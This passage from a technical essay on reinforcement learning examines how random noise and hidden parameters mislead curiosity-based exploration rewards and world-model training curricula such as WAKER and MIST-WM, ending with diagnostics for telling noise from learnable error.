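Here f predicts the next state s′, Σ is the model's estimate of the variance around that prediction, and λ sets how much of that variance to subtract. For the coin, with λ = 1 and an accurate Σ, the average reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Without the television, both agents explored more than an agent with neither reward. Adding the television made the squared-error agent visit far fewer states but had almost no effect on the agent that subtracted the variance. This result depends on the model learning Σ well, which is itself a prediction problem.

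An agent can also waste time on noise without predicting the next state. Random network distillation trains one network to match the output of a fixed random network and rewards the agent for observations where the two still differ, so it mostly rewards novelty. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested it in a grid where one room added a random number to the agent's state. The agent rewarded this way spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent learning to reach a goal. The noise lowered its success rate by about 11 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for the goal-reaching agent, so the extra time had little effect on its success.

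After 300,000 steps, the novelty-seeking agent had also covered 91 per cent of the states, against 36 per cent for the other agent. But the total of 371 states includes those that the random number created, so the higher coverage does not count in its favour as it normally would. Anyone who judges a curriculum by the variety of its data could be misled in the same way, because random noise always looks varied.

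Noise doesn't trap every exploration method. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) tested one that bases its reward on learned representations of how states relate in time. In a 256 by 256 grid with a noisy region, the agent still covered every state. But full coverage doesn't show how many steps the agent spent in the noisy region first, which is what matters when the number of episodes is fixed.

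The most relevant comparison is by Hou and colleagues, who tested learning progress against ensemble disagreement and other methods. They used noisy versions of a task built from handwritten digits, a 3D maze seen through a camera, and Atari games. Their learning-progress reward settled faster, and with it the agent visited more states in the maze and earned more game reward in Atari. They argue that methods based on uncertainty do eventually escape the noise but need many samples to do so.

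### Rewarding progress instead of error

WAKER-R, which favours environments where disagreement is falling fastest, should also shift away from the coin sooner than WAKER-M. With ideal models, after n flips, one more flip lowers disagreement by about 0.25/n². Between 100 and 10,000 flips, disagreement falls by a factor of 100, while the reduction per flip falls by a factor of 10,000. If disagreement levels off above zero, WAKER-M keeps choosing the coin, whereas WAKER-R treats it like any other environment where disagreement has stopped falling.

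WAKER-M nevertheless did better overall in the tests by Rigter and colleagues. They didn't add noise to any of their four domains, so the tests could not show WAKER-R's main advantage or which version is safer when some environments are much noisier than others.

Measuring progress on the data a model just trained on can also make noise look learnable. Suppose a model predicts a 0.5 chance that a fair coin lands heads, the coin lands heads, and training moves the prediction to 0.505. The model's absolute error on that flip falls from 0.5 to 0.495. The same thing happens on every flip, so the model appears to improve forever while learning nothing. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, argue that the improvement from one training step averages zero on pure noise. This is true if we test the updated model on a new flip, but not on the flip it just trained on.

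Hou and colleagues avoid this trap by scoring each outcome before the model trains on it. Let ε be the logarithm of the model's mean squared error on an outcome. A second network learns to predict how large ε would have been for the previous version of the model, and the reward is the difference:

$$r = \mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon^{\text{previous}}\right] - \varepsilon^{\text{current}}.$$

A change in log error measures proportional improvement. Going from 100 to 10,000 flips lowers the coin's log error by only 0.01, while reducing an error from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers its logarithm by 2.3.

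Under idealised assumptions, Hou and colleagues prove that this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information the model gained. A low reward therefore means that the model learned little, but the bound allows the reward to be high even if the model learned little. The proof therefore doesn't establish their claim that the reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain.

Bhaskara and Wang instead estimate how far the error still has to fall. They start from a reward for the total drop in error over every transition the agent has visited. Added up over the whole of training without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel. What remains for each transition is the error at the time of the visit minus the error of the finished model. Nobody knows the finished model's error in advance, so they train a small network, the critic, to estimate it:

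$$r = e(s,a) - \phi(s,a),$$

where e is the current error and φ is the critic's estimate. For the coin, e and φ both approach 0.5 in absolute terms, so the reward approaches zero. On a step that the model can learn perfectly, φ should be zero, and the reward is the whole of the current error. In a grid world that mixed learnable and random transitions, this reward produced a more accurate world model, in less training, than raw prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation. Bhaskara and Wang left out ensembles because they wanted to compare rewards that need only one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the critic is better than disagreement.

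A curriculum could use the same idea by subtracting an estimated noise floor from each environment's score. A temporary plateau would still look like noise, as it does in WAKER-R. The critic trains on the errors the model makes just after each update. If the model is stuck at an error of 0.3 on steep terrain, the critic's estimate will drift towards 0.3 and the score towards zero, even if another 100,000 steps would have sharply reduced the error.

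Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that the estimate also includes any error the model is too small to remove. They consider this an efficient use of limited capacity, and it is efficient for saving data. But if the goal is a robust model, a near-zero score on terrain the model predicts badly could hide the need for a larger model.

### A floor of uniform sampling

WAKER's uniform draws protect against both noise and plateaus. They make up 20 per cent of episodes, so every environment gets at least a fifth of the data it would get under domain randomisation, however high another environment's score is. If errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, as they do for the coin's estimated probability, a fivefold cut in data makes them about 2.2 times larger. In the example with ten environments, the errors in the other nine would be about 1.6 times larger.

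This limits the harm to other environments but doesn't recover the episodes spent on noise. There is no particular reason to think 20 per cent is the right amount when some environments are very noisy.

Feng and colleagues' main rule for MIST-WM has no such floor, and its reward term is also sensitive to noise. If an environment gives its reward on a fair coin flip, the reward-prediction loss can't average less than log 2, or about 0.69. The environment could therefore keep the highest score and supply all the new data even after the model had learned everything there was to learn about it.

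MIST-WM also learns a mask that hides irrelevant parts of the latent state from the policy. But the scoring formula uses the unmasked state, so television static that the policy never sees could still raise an environment's score.

### The television in the background

Dann and colleagues would remove the problem by changing the objective. In their example of a room with a television, an objective based on the gap between real and simulated returns does not reward a simulator for modeling the static.

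This is right for policies that ignore the screen. But their objective takes the maximum over policies, which may include one that walks when the top-left pixel is white and stands still when it is black. If each walking step earns 1 and γ = 0.99, that policy has a real return of 50. In a simulator where the screen is always black, its return is zero. Nobody would want such a policy, so it is sensible to exclude it, but the claimed immunity depends on doing so.

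Dann and colleagues also state a proposition that their minimax training can produce a much smaller gap in returns than maximum likelihood when the simulator is too limited to fit everything. Their proof sketch uses a television showing static and a deterministic simulator. They suggest that maximum likelihood may distort the important dynamics to fit the static, while the minimax solution ignores the static and gets them exactly right.

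The sketch is about the gap in returns, but the proposition is about the game with a critic, for example one that measures total variation distance. In that game, static makes the error almost the same whether or not the simulator models the robot correctly. If the screen has only ten black and white pixels, a deterministic simulator that predicts the robot perfectly still has a total variation error of 1,023/1,024, because it predicts the whole screen correctly only once in 1,024 frames. A simulator that also gets the robot wrong has an error of 1. Squared error would work better here, because the simulator could predict grey for each pixel without predicting the robot any less accurately.

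The surrogate that Dann and colleagues use for exploration isn't immune to the television either. It rewards the agent for the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated next states, which include the television's pixels. If a 64 by 64 screen shows static and the simulator always predicts grey, each pixel is off by 0.5, so the Euclidean distance between the real and predicted images is 32 on every frame. If the simulator misplaces the robot's foot by 10 cm, and the state records positions in metres, the distance is 0.1. An error-seeking agent would therefore watch the television, and its reward for doing so would never fall with the simulator that leaves out the static, which Dann and colleagues call perfect. A simulator that can learn the distribution of the static would eventually remove the reward, but only by using capacity to model the static, which the argument was meant to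 avoid.

The task reward added to the exploration reward is meant to keep the policy above some minimum return, but how well it works depends on the weights of the two rewards. If walking earns a task reward of 1 per step and watching television static earns an exploration reward of 32, an equal mixture won't keep the robot away from the television.

None of their experiments includes a television. The experiment with wind in a narrow gap comes closest, because random jitter affects the agent's movement in the open area and shows up as error in the deterministic simulator. But the jitter is equally strong throughout the open area, so it doesn't lead the sampler to favor one part of that area over another.

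The value-gap argument supports ignoring the television when choosing environments only if the designer knows the task and scores environments by the television's effect on returns. WAKER can't do this because it has no task during data collection.

### Errors that depend on a hidden parameter

Some errors persist even when nothing in the environment is random. Suppose one of the two identical-looking floors in the earlier example is icy and the other is dry, and the robot's first step always slips on ice and never on dry ground. The model's best prediction for that step is a slip probability equal to the frequency of such slips in the data.

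If half of the episodes are on ice, the model predicts a slip with probability 0.5, and its total variation error is 0.5 on both floors. Collecting more data on ice reduces the error there but raises it by the same amount on dry ground. With 90 per cent of episodes on ice, the error is 0.1 on ice and 0.9 on dry ground. The larger of the two errors can never fall below 0.5.

This is the world-model version of the T-maze problem that Beukman and colleagues found in policy curricula. A curriculum that measures error directly could alternate between the two floors while the model still had much to learn about hills. WAKER's disagreement score should avoid this because all ten networks can predict the same slip frequency, but the score would then be low in an environment that the model predicts badly.

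For a world model, the equivalent of Beukman and colleagues' solution might be to set an environment aside once its error stops falling and continue training on the others. One would have to keep checking those set aside, because training on hills could make the model worse at predicting the first step on ice.

Skewed sampling can also teach the model the wrong probabilities for a hidden parameter. Rigter and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Minqi Jiang and colleagues, *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, which addresses this problem in curricula for policies. In the floor example, suppose only 10 per cent of the floors the robot will meet are icy, but the curriculum has balanced the errors by collecting half of its data on ice. A fast start scores 10 on dry ground and −20 on ice, and a cautious start always scores 4. In reality the fast start averages 7.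 In a world model that predicts ice half the time it averages −5, so the agent learns to start cautiously and loses an average of 3 points per episode.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the designer's goal. The largest regret is 6 for the cautious start, on dry ground, and 24 for the fast start, on ice. Minimax regret therefore selects the cautious start, however often ice occurs. But if the designer knows that ice is rare and cares about average return, it is a mistake, because the curriculum has taught the robot the wrong frequency of ice.

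The bias fades if the robot soon gets evidence about the floor. Going from 10 to 50 per cent ice multiplies the odds of ice by nine, and two observations that are each three times as likely on dry ground as on ice would cancel that increase. If the robot never gets such evidence, the bias lasts for the whole episode.

A designer who knows the real frequencies can correct for it by giving each dry episode nine times the weight of an icy one when training the model. This loses roughly as much information as throwing away 39 per cent of the data. The alternative is to use the curriculum only for parameters that the robot can observe, such as bump height, and to draw hidden ones at their natural frequency.

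As of December 2026, no one appears to have tested for either failure in a curriculum for training world models. The WAKER experiments were unlikely to reveal them, because the camera shows the terrain or the whole arena with its blocks. WAKER-M's good average performance in those domains is therefore little evidence that it would perform well when friction or weight is hidden.

### Signs that more data is not helping

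The clearest warning is a score that stays high and flat while its environment's share of the data grows. In the coin example, doubling the data halves the disagreement. Real networks won't follow this exactly, but if an environment's data has doubled twice and its score has barely changed, something other than a lack of data is probably keeping the score high. WAKER's running averages respond slowly, so the score needs time to reflect the added data.

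The score alone doesn't show the cause. It helps to hold out a few episodes from each environment and regularly measure the model's prediction error on them.

| Ensemble disagreement | Error on held-out episodes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Falling | The model is learning from the new data |
| Falling | Flat | Randomness, a hidden parameter or a mistake that all the networks share |
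| Flat | Falling | The model is improving, but the ensemble hasn't settled |
| Flat | Flat | Complex noise, a model that is too small or a temporary plateau |

In a simulator, one can also repeat the same action from the same state, with the same θ, perhaps 50 times. If the spread of the outcomes is about as large as the model's prediction error, the remaining error is mostly noise, and one can cut the environment's share of the data. If the outcome is the same every time, noise isn't the cause. A longer history or another sensor may reveal a hidden parameter, and a larger model may fit what the current one can't.
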